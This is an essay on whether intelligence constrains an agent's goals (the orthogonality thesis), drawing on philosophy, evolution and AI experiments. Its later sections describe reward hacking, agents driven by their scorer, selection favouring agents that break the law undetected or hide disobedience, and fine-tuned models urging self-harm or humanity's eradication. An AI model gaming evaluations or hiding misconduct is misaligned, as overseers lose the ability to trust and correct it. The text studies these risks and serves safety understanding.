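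Neither position implies that an intelligent agent has truth as a final goal. If Cowie is right, a paperclip maximizer's reasons to believe the truth come from its interest in paperclips. If Kelly is right, it has those reasons whatever it wants, even if it doesn't want truth.

Kelly's view could still help a critic of the orthogonality thesis indirectly. If reason can require us to believe certain things regardless of our goals, perhaps it can also require us to have certain goals. Parfit held a similar view about the man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. But a critic would need a separate argument for each such requirement, and would also need to show that an agent can't be good at prediction and planning while violating it. The man in Parfit's example appears to be good at both despite his indifference to that pain.

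### From true beliefs to good behavior

A thinker that loved truth might still be cruel, for instance by experimenting on people to find out how they respond to pain. An argument that aiming at truth leads to benevolence therefore needs moral truths that motivate anyone who believes them. *Superintelligence 9*, a 2014 reading-group post on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, quotes the philosopher John Danaher on what he calls the motivating belief objection, that a superintelligent being would discover such truths and act on them. Danaher notes that even if the being acted morally, whether this would be good for us depends on what the moral facts are.

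Bostrom replies that other desires might override moral beliefs. Danaher thinks a firm believer in moral facts would reject this reply, because moral beliefs are the ones most likely to be overwhelming. A participant in the discussion thought the reply added little anyway. Motives are strong or weak only relative to one another, so saying that other desires always override moral beliefs just means that moral beliefs motivate weakly.

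Danaher found it harder to answer Bostrom's point that intelligence may not bring true beliefs in the domains we would like. The value of information partly supports this point. A paperclip maximizer would want to know what people believe about right and wrong because this helps predict their behavior. But it can predict people who think lying is wrong without settling whether they are correct, much as an atheist can predict when a church will be full. It might still discover the moral truth, especially if that truth follows from facts it needs for other purposes. Even then, the argument requires that the belief motivate every possible mind that holds it, a premise that followers of Hume reject.

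### Aims that every agent might have

Constitutivism is the view that anyone who acts must have certain aims, because having those aims is part of acting. Similarly, someone who moves chess pieces without trying to checkmate their opponent isn't playing chess, because trying to checkmate is part of playing the game.

Korsgaard and Velleman disagree about what all agents must aim at. Christine Korsgaard, in *Self-Constitution* (2009), argues that every agent has to unify itself as the author of what it does, and that this commits it to moral principles. Velleman proposes that agents aim to make sense of what they are doing. His view would establish something closer to a built-in interest in truth, but only the truth about oneself. A paperclip maximizer could have that interest too, and would easily satisfy it, because it would know that it was building a steel mill, for example, to make more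 paperclips.

David Enoch objected to constitutivism in "Agency, Shmagency" (2006). Even if agency requires a certain aim, Enoch says he could be content to be a "shmagent", which is very similar to an agent but lacks the aim. A definition of agency gives you no reason to be an agent, just as the rules of chess define what counts as playing but give you no reason to play.

Luca Ferrero replied in "Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency" (2009) that we can't opt out of agency, because anyone who asks whether to be an agent is already weighing reasons, which is what agents do. Enoch answered in "Shmagency Revisited" (2011) that being unable to opt out of agency doesn't by itself give us a reason to care about meeting its standards.

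Ferrero's reply is somewhat persuasive as an answer to a person who asks why she should be an agent, but much less so as an answer to an engineer who asks what kind of machine to build. The engineer can remain an agent and still build a shmagent. If the machine predicts and plans as well as any agent, Bostrom's thesis is just as worrying whether we call it an agent or a shmagent. To avoid this conclusion, a constitutivist would have to show that no system could predict and plan well without the aim that constitutivists consider built into agency, which can't be shown by analyzing the word "agent".

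### Intelligence as its own goal

The philosopher Nick Land claims that intelligence has an end of its own, which is to increase. He makes part of the case in a blog post called "Against Orthogonality", which Malcolm Pollack quotes in *Of Machines and Monkeys* (2017). Land starts with the shared means of instrumental convergence, which he calls "Omohundro drives" after the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, and claims that they "exhaust the domain of real purposes". His main evidence is the historical claim that "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value." Land means that every final goal (terminal value) began as a means and became an end through overgrowth (hypertrophy).

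This could be true without supporting his conclusion. A miser may at first want money for what it buys and later want it for its own sake, and a sailor who learns to tie knots for the sake of the boat may come to love knots. Neither of these final goals is the growth of intelligence. If useful things can turn into final goals, we should expect many different final goals, including some strange ones. And however goals have arisen in nature so far, an engineer might give a machine a goal directly.

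Pollack finds the historical claim plausible but objects that Land's further claim, that it is hopeless to look for purposes outside nature, is a statement of faith. He adds that if there are no such purposes, he can choose any goal he likes, such as loving his neighbour. That conclusion is much closer to orthogonality than to Land's view.

Land has a better argument. Jessica Taylor, who used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), discusses it at length in *Book Review* (2024), her review of *Xenosystems*, a collection of Land's posts. In a well-known thought experiment about goal preservation, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to commit murder. Land thinks this case teaches us little and proposes a different pill, which would make you vastly more intelligent but might change what you want in ways nobody can predict. He then asks whether we trust anything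 more than intelligence to guide us to the right thing. Someone who says yes has to stop thinking at some point to protect that answer, while someone who says no has what Land calls the "will-to-think".

Taylor is inclined to agree with Land about people. Human values, as they stand, cover little of the universe, so we have to think to apply them at all, and she doubts that a rabbit's values could determine how to arrange the stars. But she doesn't think Land has ruled out a paperclip maximizer with a consistent utility function, because such an agent already thinks a great deal and a bit more reflection wouldn't significantly change what it does.

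Land's question is also easier for a paperclip maximizer than for us, because the maximizer isn't trying to find "the right thing" and doesn't need a guide to it. It would take the pill if the extra paperclips it could make with more intelligence outweighed the risk of losing interest in them. The will-to-think appeals to people partly because they already suspect that some of their goals are mistaken.

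Land finally asks who will win if some agents think freely and others refuse. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) develops this question into an argument about competition. It concedes that pure reason cannot compel a mind that starts with no assumptions, but claims that where agents compete and improve themselves, those whose goals naturally involve greater intelligence, more options and better models of the world have a systematic advantage. On this account, if agents eventually converge on anything, it will be "intelligence optimization itself", not paperclips or human morality.

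But an agent can pursue intelligence just as hard for the sake of paperclips. While dangerous rivals remained, a sensible paperclip maximizer would spend its steel on computers and defences and make paperclips later. It would fall behind only if it spent resources on paperclips too early. An agent that loved thinking for its own sake could make the opposite mistake and keep thinking when it needed to fight, and Taylor mentions poor readiness for combat as a possible weakness of the will-to-think. So competition gives agents a strong reason to seek intelligence, but it doesn't clearly favour those that seek it as a final goal. Even if it did, that would not make the winners benevolent, and *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* does not guarantee that they would be compatible with human beings.

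### The obliqueness thesis

Taylor's own view lies between Land's and Bostrom's. Taylor (2024), in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, takes two versions of the orthogonality thesis from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The weak version, which is close to Bostrom's, is that arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist with any kind of goal. The strong version is that combining intelligence with a goal adds no difficulty beyond that of computing the goal itself. Taylor understands this roughly as

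$$K(\text{agent})\approx K(\text{intelligence})+K(\text{goal})+\text{constant}$$

where *K* is Kolmogorov complexity, as in the formula for universal intelligence. At the other extreme is what she calls the diagonality thesis: "Final goals tend to converge to a point as intelligence increases." Taylor rejects both the strong version and diagonality. She thinks that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without making all agents' values the same, and that minds have "Oblique components" that don't divide neatly into beliefs and goals.

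One of Taylor's arguments concerns consistency. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap. After three swaps they have the drink they started with and are three pennies poorer. A very intelligent agent would tend to get rid of such preferences, while a simple agent can't be fully consistent because the calculations are too hard. So some sets of preferences fit some levels of intelligence better than others. This counts against the strong version, but it restricts only the pattern of an agent's preferences. An agent can want paperclips consistently, and Taylor uses the freedom to choose a utility function as an argument against diagonality.

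Another argument starts from the fact that an agent's choices don't reveal its beliefs and values separately. An ideal agent picks the action *a* with the highest total of

$$\sum_w P(w)\,U(a,w)$$

where *P*(*w*) is the probability it gives to a possible world *w*, and *U*(*a*,*w*) is how much it values the result of doing *a* there. If we double the probability of certain worlds relative to the others and halve the values of results in them, the agent makes the same choices. For example, Carol thinks the chance of rain is one in three. Dora thinks it is one in two, but she cares half as much as Carol about anything that happens if it rains. They will always agree about whether to take an umbrella. Since we wouldn't expect beliefs to be independent of intelligence, Taylor infers that values are probably not independent of it either.

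Taylor considers this argument weaker than the one about consistency. A natural reply is that evidence corrects beliefs in a way that it doesn't correct concerns. If Carol and Dora both keep good records of the weather, their estimates of the chance of rain will converge, but neither has to change how much she cares about getting wet. Taylor answers that minds may not divide so cleanly into a part that changes on reflection and a part that stays fixed.

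Her model for this is logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Programs bet on the statements in a kind of market, and a theorem prover settles the bets. Some statements can be neither proved nor refuted, and different versions of the method can disagree forever about their probabilities. Within each version, though, these probabilities shift over time to become consistent with one another, and it is hard to know in advance which statements can't be settled. The probabilities therefore change with further thinking, as final goals are supposed not to, but different versions need not converge on the same ones, as they would on knowledge. If we added a symbol for "utility" to the system, further thinking would change its judgments about which outcomes have high utility.

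One could object that applying a goal differently isn't the same as having a different goal. A judge who learns more about a case may change her verdict without changing the law. This objection is stronger for a precise goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, than for a goal like making people happy, because thinking about what happiness is may partly involve deciding what to want.

Taylor's argument from ontology (a theory of what exists) raises the same problem for physical goals. An agent's goals normally refer to things in its picture of the world, and intelligent agents revise that picture. Paperclips are a natural category for a creature that handles paper, but the category may look arbitrary to an agent that thinks in terms of fundamental physics. Taylor says the known ways of translating an old goal into a new picture of the world are unsatisfying. However, people didn't stop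 wanting water when they learned it consists of molecules. A paperclip maximizer might have to decide arbitrarily whether some bent wires count as paperclips, but it could still fill the world with objects we would all recognize as paperclips.

Yudkowsky argues for orthogonality mainly by imagining aliens who will pay a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make lots of paperclips, so an agent that wanted them for their own sake shouldn't either. Taylor accepts most of this but points out that the example replaces a strange goal with a strange belief. A more intelligent person might change her mind about which aliens were honest, and would then behave differently. But a paperclip maximizer doesn't want paperclips because it expects payment, so no discovery about aliens would stop it wanting them.

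Taylor's arguments make a good case against the strong version of orthogonality. They are less effective against Bostrom's claim, and she says only that they put the weak version in doubt. She guesses "very intuitively and roughly" that intelligence and values are 3 degrees apart, or almost diagonal, but admits it is unclear what question this answers. Her arguments don't show that the angle is so small. They suggest that thinking makes values more consistent and better adapted to an accurate picture of the world, which is compatible with many different final goals.

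The researcher Wei Dai raised a practical objection in the comments. If mature superintelligences don't all end up with the same values, and we could accept only some of those values, then it matters as much as ever which ones they have. He added that Yudkowsky had recognized similar complications early on, in his proposal that an AI should follow what people would want after further thought. Taylor says explicitly that obliqueness doesn't imply that such systems would be morally good, so she wouldn't claim that it makes superintelligence safe.

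### Judging goals as part of intelligence

In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) use the name "instrumentality thesis" for the view that intelligence is only a means to whatever ends an agent has. They suggest that a definition could instead count "the ability to determine what goals are worth pursuing" as a form of intelligence. An agent with this ability could judge for itself the goals people gave it, and might resist them. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon have likewise argued that general intelligence would include reflection on goals.

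Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say that Bostrom calls the instrumentality thesis the orthogonality thesis, but the instrumentality thesis is about what the word "intelligence" should cover, while the orthogonality thesis is about which agents could exist. Someone could accept the broader definition of intelligence and still think that a machine could be brilliant at prediction and planning but hopeless at judging goals. As with Hibbard's smiley-face machine, the broader definition would change only what we call such a machine.

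An agent might also be good at judging goals without acting on its judgments. It could correctly conclude that paperclips are not worth maximizing and still maximize them. To rule this out, the definition of intelligence would have to require that the agent's judgments govern its final goals. If the definition also required those judgments to be correct, and if benevolent goals are the ones worth pursuing, then every intelligent agent would be benevolent by definition.

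Blili-Hamelin and colleagues present the definition as a choice about what to build. They ask whether people want completely subservient machines or ones that can help decide which goals are worthwhile. That choice would hardly arise if every sufficiently capable machine came to judge goals well without anyone designing it to. They don't claim that machines will become benevolent as they become better at solving problems.

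## Evidence from evolution and human psychology

Even if nothing about belief or agency ties intelligence to particular goals, the process that makes a mind intelligent might still give it particular goals. Natural selection is the obvious process to examine because it is the only one that has certainly produced general intelligence. It selected for fitness for billions of years. If long and severe selection for something made it a final goal of the resulting minds, we would expect people to want fitness for its own sake.

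### Selection for fitness without a desire for it

The evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, wrote that organisms "are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". An animal mostly acts on dispositions that helped its ancestors reproduce, rather than working out what would help it reproduce now. Sugar and fat were scarce for our ancestors, so those who liked them got more of the calories they needed. Many people now get too many calories, but they like sugar as much as ever. As LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* points out, if our sense of taste worked to maximize fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients might begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful.

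Contraception is a clearer case because it prevents reproduction itself. Selection favoured people who wanted sex and cared for the children that resulted, and for most of history those desires were enough to keep people reproducing. Hundreds of millions of people now use reliable contraception to have sex without having children. Inventing the pill took a detailed understanding of reproduction, so people used their intelligence to satisfy a desire that selection had given them while avoiding the reproduction it had been selected for. A man whose final goal was to have as many descendants as possible would be eager to donate to a sperm bank.

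An organism acting on its adaptations is not maximizing fitness in the way that a chess program following its instructions is maximizing its chance of winning. The chess program compares possible moves by how likely they are to win, so it chooses differently when its opponent does something unexpected. Nothing in the human body compares ice cream with lettuce by how many grandchildren each will lead to. An earlier paper by the same psychologists, *The Past Explains the Present* (1990), argues that organisms behave adaptively, apart from chance, only because past selection shaped their adaptations and present conditions resemble past ones. When conditions change, the behavior can continue without the benefit, as with the maze agent that learned to seek red things because every door in its training was red.

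As Hubinger and colleagues noted, a criterion can shape a mind without becoming its goal. This counts against expecting a system to want accurate predictions merely because its training rewarded them, but it doesn't show that selection leaves goals arbitrary. Selection didn't make people want fitness itself, yet it narrowed the range of things they do want. People want food, warmth, sex, company, status and the welfare of their children, all of which contributed to fitness in ancestral conditions. Some people spend years memorizing the digits of pi, but they also want food and approval.

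Bostrom can accept this, since he expects evolved aliens to have familiar concerns too. The narrowing counts against his thesis only if it happened because any intelligent mind would need values of this kind, rather than because our ancestors had to reproduce. Heylighen argues that any intelligent mind would need them.

### Values as a filter for relevance

Heylighen defines values broadly, as systematic preferences among options. Even a single cell's membrane embodies a primitive value system, because it lets in food and keeps out toxins. A bacterium changes direction when the concentration of food around it falls. In more complex animals, newer mechanisms that stand in for natural selection supplement older ones. Pain makes an animal withdraw before an injury gets worse, and a person who sees a thorn bush can imagine the pain and walk around the bush.

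Donald Campbell called this arrangement a nested hierarchy of vicarious selectors. Each selector responds to its own aspect of a situation, and nothing combines their outputs into a single score. An animal may approach food despite a little fear, then hear a twig crack and run. Heylighen regards the resulting inconsistency as a strength, because concerns that are overridden in one situation can prevail in another, which keeps any single aim from being pursued to extremes.

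On this account, values also do much of the work that we usually credit to intelligence. An animal's vision doesn't give it a neutral picture of its surroundings but picks out dangers and opportunities. Heylighen therefore calls values "relevance filters", drawing on work by the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke. Without such a filter, an agent would face the explosion of combinations that he thinks no computer could search, a difficulty known in AI as the frame problem. In chess, a player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, so the number of possible sequences is roughly

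$$30^{60}\approx 4\times 10^{88}$$

which is more than the number of particles in the universe. If a language model writes an answer of 500 words using a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10<sup>2000</sup> possible answers. Outside games and texts, there is no limit to what could happen next.

Heylighen uses this to argue that a strict utility maximizer could never carry out the plans that people fear. Suppose a paperclip maximizer decides to remove every obstacle to making paperclips. Those obstacles would include hurricanes, termites, software bugs and nesting birds, and it would also have to work out how its remedies affect one another. For example, replacing wood with metal stops the termites but allows rust, and replacing the metal with concrete allows concrete rot.

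In his view, language models avoid the explosion because they never search through all possible answers. They generate a plausible next word given the text so far, and what is plausible depends on what the people who wrote their training texts knew and found acceptable. A model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will probably continue with "morally wrong" and almost certainly not with "a type of motor sport". Developers then use ratings from people to make satisfactory answers even more likely. He exempts these systems from the orthogonality thesis because the same process favours both correct answers and good ones.

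Heylighen's conclusion goes further than his argument. He thinks published texts are very unlikely to include plans for murder or theft, but crime novels and court records are full of them, and a model that predicts such texts well must be able to continue a murderer's train of thought. He also says developers have to teach models to refuse requests such as how to make a bomb, and users can sometimes get round the refusals. This training would be unnecessary if a model's knowledge were inseparable from good values. His argument makes it plausible that a model trained on human writing picks up conventional values along with its knowledge, but experiments are needed to find out whether further training can separate the two.

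His argument about the number of possibilities has a similar gap. The manager of an ordinary paperclip factory can't list everything that could go wrong, yet the factory still makes paperclips. A maximizer would be dangerous if it found very good plans, even if it never found the best one. To rule out such a maximizer, Heylighen needs the narrower claim that an agent with only one final goal couldn't develop a good enough sense of what is relevant.

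### What AlphaZero shows about the argument

Chess is Heylighen's own example, and a program has already developed such a sense there. AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind announced in 2017, began with the rules and random play and used no human games. Its neural network takes a position and produces an estimate *v* of how the game will end, together with a probability $p_a$ for each possible move *a*. AlphaZero uses these numbers to explore the promising moves and ignore most of the rest. After games against itself, training adjusts the network to reduce

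$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a$$

plus a small penalty that keeps the network's parameters from growing too large. Here *z* is the actual result, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and $\pi_a$ is roughly the share of its search that AlphaZero spent on move *a*. Reducing the first term brings the estimates closer to the results of real games. Reducing the second teaches the network to suggest immediately the moves that it previously found only by searching.

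A filter like this greatly reduces the work of searching. Looking six moves ahead means examining 729 million sequences with 30 options per move, but only 729 with three. AlphaZero beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second.

AlphaZero therefore learned many local preferences, such as for positions where its king is safe, and these count as values in Heylighen's broad sense. But it learned them all from the results of games, and it combines them into a single number, which Heylighen says living things don't do. It will also give up its queen if it estimates that this improves its chances. So preferences that all serve one criterion can form an effective filter, and an agent doesn't always need independent values to avoid the combinatorial explosion.

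AlphaZero's success at board games only partly answers a claim about open environments, though. AlphaZero could see the whole board, calculate exactly what each move would do and learn the result soon afterwards, and it played tens of millions of training games. A paperclip maximizer couldn't replay the history of the world tens of millions of times to find out which version produced the most paperclips. Heylighen accepts that more computing power greatly improves performance at chess, coding and proving theorems, but he thinks most real decisions are different because they involve people, markets or the weather, where the information needed for a reliable prediction may not exist.

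But a maximizer in the open world wouldn't have to learn everything from final results. It could learn how materials and people behave by predicting them, or draw on what people already know about what matters in a given situation. People with different goals can use the same knowledge, as when a burglar and a locksmith notice much the same things about a door. Heylighen has good reason to expect that a capable agent would have many learned preferences about what to pay attention to and what to try first. He doesn't show that these preferences must be final goals, or that an agent that borrows them from people must also care about the same things people do.

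### Competition among AI systems

Heylighen makes an exception for AI systems that can reproduce. He thinks people currently select AI for its usefulness, which favours compliant and even sycophantic systems. If AI agents could make copies of themselves and the copies varied, selection would instead favour whichever agents made the most copies, and these might compete with people for electricity. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition between companies and between countries could favour self-interested systems even while people still choose which ones to use.

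Hendrycks relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. AI systems could easily meet all three, because companies adapt agents to different tasks, build new versions from old ones and copy whatever succeeds. Hendrycks adds that natural selection usually favors selfish behavior, by which he means behavior that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mother is then ready to mate sooner. A gene that made males care for all cubs would soon die out.

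In one of his examples, some companies tell their agents not to break the law, while less responsible ones tell theirs not to get caught. An agent of the second kind has every option that the first kind has and a few more, so it will tend to do better. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the general mathematical description of selection, shows what happens next. If copies are exact, it reduces to

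$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}$$

where *z* is 1 for an agent that will break the law when it can do so undetected and 0 for any other agent, *w* is how many copies of the agent there are in the next round, and a bar indicates an average. The covariance is positive if the lawbreakers get copied more. Suppose 10 agents out of 100 are lawbreakers, and companies make an average of 1.2 copies of each of them and one copy of each of the others. The lawbreakers' share rises from 10% to about 11.8% after one round, to about half after 12 rounds and to about 90% after 24.

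Every agent in this example keeps the goal it started with, and selection changes only how common each goal is. The competing agents that Miller and colleagues imagined, by contrast, rewrite their own goals because they see an advantage in it. Hendrycks's argument even depends on something close to orthogonality, since selection can favour some goals over others only if capable agents can differ in their goals. The argument also doesn't imply that the winners will value spreading for its own sake, since an agent might copy itself only to get more paperclips.

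In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry finds it strange that discussions of AI risk have neglected evolutionary arguments in favour of instrumental convergence. He writes that natural selection is a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, while instrumental convergence depends on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected.

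But Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that Hendrycks hasn't shown that AI will become selfish. They object that Lewontin's conditions are minimal and that the breeding of domestic animals meets them too. Breeders can select for docility, and companies can do the same with AI even while competing ruthlessly for customers. They add that AI development differs from natural selection because engineers make deliberate changes, sometimes redesign a system completely, and borrow features from rival systems, so there are no clearly separate lines of descent. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems which "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision could be very dangerous.

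The comparison with domestication shows that selfishness doesn't follow from Lewontin's conditions alone, but it is less reassuring about traits that buyers can't see. A farmer soon finds out which dog bites the sheep, but a company may learn only that an agent increased its profits, not how. Hendrycks notes that merely appearing useful could also help an AI spread. People can't reliably breed for obedience if they can't tell obedient agents from those that hide their disobedience.

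### Intelligence and curiosity in people

People differ in both intelligence and curiosity, so psychologists can check whether more intelligent people tend to be more curious. *The Relationship of Need for Cognition and Typical Intellectual Engagement with Intelligence* (Schweitzer, Lindenberg and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of many earlier studies. "Need for cognition" is a person's tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking, and typical intellectual engagement is a closely related trait. Researchers measure both with questionnaires that ask, for instance, whether people prefer complex problems to simple ones.

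Across 8,479 participants, the correlation between these traits and general intelligence was 0.23, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in one statistically account for only about 5% of the differences in the other. If both follow a bell curve, a person of above-average intelligence has about a 57% chance of enjoying thinking more than average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The correlation was 0.18 for the ability to solve unfamiliar problems and 0.26 for acquired knowledge, perhaps because people who enjoy thinking read more. Results varied enough that Schweitzer and colleagues estimated the correlation in a new study could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.44. Correcting for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects reduced the overall correlation from 0.23 to 0.21.

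Schweitzer and colleagues discuss several possible explanations. Curious people may seek out stimulating surroundings that develop their abilities. Able people may come to enjoy difficult tasks because they succeed at them. People who like thinking may also try harder on the tests. The fixed reading requires that intelligence produce the interest, and only the second explanation has it doing so. That explanation depends on the human tendency to enjoy what we are good at, and a machine could solve many problems without coming to enjoy them.

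Enjoying difficult thought is also not the same as valuing truth. An ingenious fraudster might sincerely say that he loves finding new solutions to problems. And at least within the human range, high intelligence doesn't guarantee even this enjoyment. Its correlation with enjoying thinking is only 0.23, so there must be many highly intelligent people who don't particularly enjoy it.

### What one species can show

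A much higher correlation wouldn't have settled what is possible for other minds. No mammal, bird or reptile has six legs, though six legs work well for ants. All three groups descend from an ancestor with four limbs, so their thousands of species are closer to a single observation. Humans likewise inherited their brains and desires from the same ancestors. If every intelligent person in history had loved truth, the reason might be that intelligence requires a love of truth, or only that our ancestors happened to have both.

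Comparing humans with other intelligent animals provides a little evidence about what intelligence requires. Octopuses and humans evolved their intelligence largely separately, but natural selection produced both, so the comparison can't separate what intelligence requires from what survival and reproduction require.

Evidence from one species can still refute a claim about all intelligent minds. For example, a brilliant person who never wants children shows that high intelligence doesn't require a desire to reproduce. But the fact that no human has ever cared only about paperclips doesn't show that a mind with a different origin couldn't. Language models have a different origin in one sense, but if Heylighen is right, they take their values from human writing, so they aren't independent of our history. AlphaZero learned nothing from human games, but it can only play board games.

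## Tests on trained AI systems

Researchers can rerun AI training with a different criterion, which they can't do with evolution. They can then test the trained system in situations its training never covered, or train it further and compare its abilities and behavior before and after. These tests can show what present methods tend to produce, and one capable system with an unexpected goal is enough to show that such a system is possible. They can't rule out any combination of intelligence and goals, since a different training method might produce it.

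### Whether the training criterion becomes the goal

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play it by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded actions more likely. Only reaching the coin earned a reward, and during training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

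Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what training rewarded. They built a version of the maze agent that Hubinger and colleagues had imagined. They rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time.

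The CoinRun agent was rewarded for collecting coins, but it is hard to say what goal it learned, because its two parts favoured different things. The "critic", which estimated how much reward would follow, favoured the wall at the end of the level, while the "actor", which chose the moves, kept moving right. Langosco and colleagues checked the critic's estimates for 950 images from the game. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. The researchers then let the agent pass through the wall. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got there.

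As with the brick, one can describe any behavior as the pursuit of some goal, so Langosco and colleagues needed a way to tell a wrong goal from incompetence. They compared how probable a program's path would be if it were pursuing some reward and if it were following a fixed rule without a goal. In a small grid world, one program walked to the place where its target used to be, and the method gave a 99.99% probability that it was pursuing a goal. Another program got stuck when its starting point changed, and the method gave a probability of about 7%. Langosco and colleagues admit that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

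In another of their games, an agent got a reward for opening chests and used up a key each time. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. This fits Nick Land's claim that final goals begin as means to other goals quite well, but the goal this agent acquired was collecting keys, not increasing its intelligence.

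More varied training can prevent this kind of failure. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at pursuing it in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level collected them anywhere in the level. So a system can learn to pursue its training criterion, or something very close to it, if training includes cases that distinguish the criterion from its substitutes. This gives the fixed reading some support, but the agents learned to pursue coins because the designers chose to reward them for it. An agent rewarded for reaching the end of the level would presumably have become just as good at jumping.

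Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the same problem on a larger scale. They trained 108 agents to find colored shapes in mazes. Twelve agents learned to find a single object, such as a red cross, and the other 96 learned to find one object and then had a second stage of training, usually with a different one. Brown and Young then tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some with colors or shapes that no agent had seen before. They checked whether each agent's choices fitted a list of scores *s*, one for each object, such that

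$$P(A\text{ rather than }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

If A scores one point more than B, the agent should choose A about 73% of the time. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the rest. The training had not rewarded consistent choices between unfamiliar objects, so this consistency tells us something about how such agents generalize.

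Brown and Young's agents tended to choose objects by shape more than color, unlike the agent that preferred the yellow gem. Preferences from the first stage of training often persisted through the second, and when the two objects shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably. An agent's goals therefore depended on its whole training history and on which features it learned most easily. Brown and Young could still predict those goals fairly well from the training history, using a model with only a few variables. These were small agents in toy mazes, so it is uncertain how far the pattern extends to systems with much more general abilities.

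With language models, the problem often starts with the criterion itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what the score is supposed to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that language models can also reason about how people are evaluating them, which no CoinRun agent could do. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the agents in one cyber evaluation seemed to be driven mainly by understanding its scorer.

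An agent that cares about its scorer is perhaps the closest practical example of an agent whose training criterion has become its goal. But an agent could behave the same way because it simply aims to finish the task, or out of habits that earned high scores in the past. If it does aim for a high score, its target is whatever number the scoring program produces, which may have little to do with truth or skill.

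### Changing values without losing knowledge

Reward hacking can also cause emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. In a November 2025 study by Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, reward hacking in the kind of reinforcement learning used for commercial models led to misaligned behavior more generally (cited in Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*).

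Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 and published a journal version in 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, training it further on a small set of examples that contained only insecure computer code. According to Domingues and colleagues, the model then responded to prompts unrelated to programming by telling users to electrocute themselves, suggesting violence as a way to make money quickly and calling for the eradication of humanity.

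Heylighen had argued that language models learn human values along with human knowledge, so these experiments help show whether further training can separate the two. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models after narrow fine-tuning, one each in medicine, finance and sports, and collected eight answers from each model to each of 168 unrelated prompts. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the financial model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%, so even these models usually answered acceptably.

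A model can also give terrible advice because training has damaged its ability to interpret questions. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) checked for this after fine-tuning the model Qwen3.6-27B on wrong claims about either Brexit or the Cannabis Act. The resulting models were misaligned, but their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, stayed within about one point of the original model's. They were worse at following instructions, scoring about five to eight points below models fine-tuned on true claims. Their compliance with harmful requests didn't rise consistently. Of the three models in each group, the one trained on wrong claims was the most compliant in the Brexit group and the least compliant in the Cannabis Act group.

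This is fairly good evidence that a language model's behavior can change while its knowledge stays almost the same. It is weaker evidence about intelligence in Bostrom's sense, because a multiple-choice test doesn't measure planning. A model could keep all its knowledge of chemistry and steel and still be poor at pursuing a new goal over several weeks.

To measure the change more carefully, Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on thirteen sets of examples known to cause it. They tested the models on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behavior, such as deception, discrimination and hostility to humans. They left out items on the subject of the training, since a model trained to give bad medical advice would be expected to give more of it. For twelve of the thirteen sets, they also fine-tuned each model on the same prompts with good answers, and these models showed almost no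 increase in bad behavior. The content of the answers therefore caused the increase, rather than fine-tuning itself.

Domingues and colleagues also found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways. They fine-tuned each model only once on each training set, so some of the differences between models may be due to chance. Earlier researchers had noticed that training on insecure code tended to produce models that sought control or violated privacy, while training on incorrect advice produced models that recommended harmful things.

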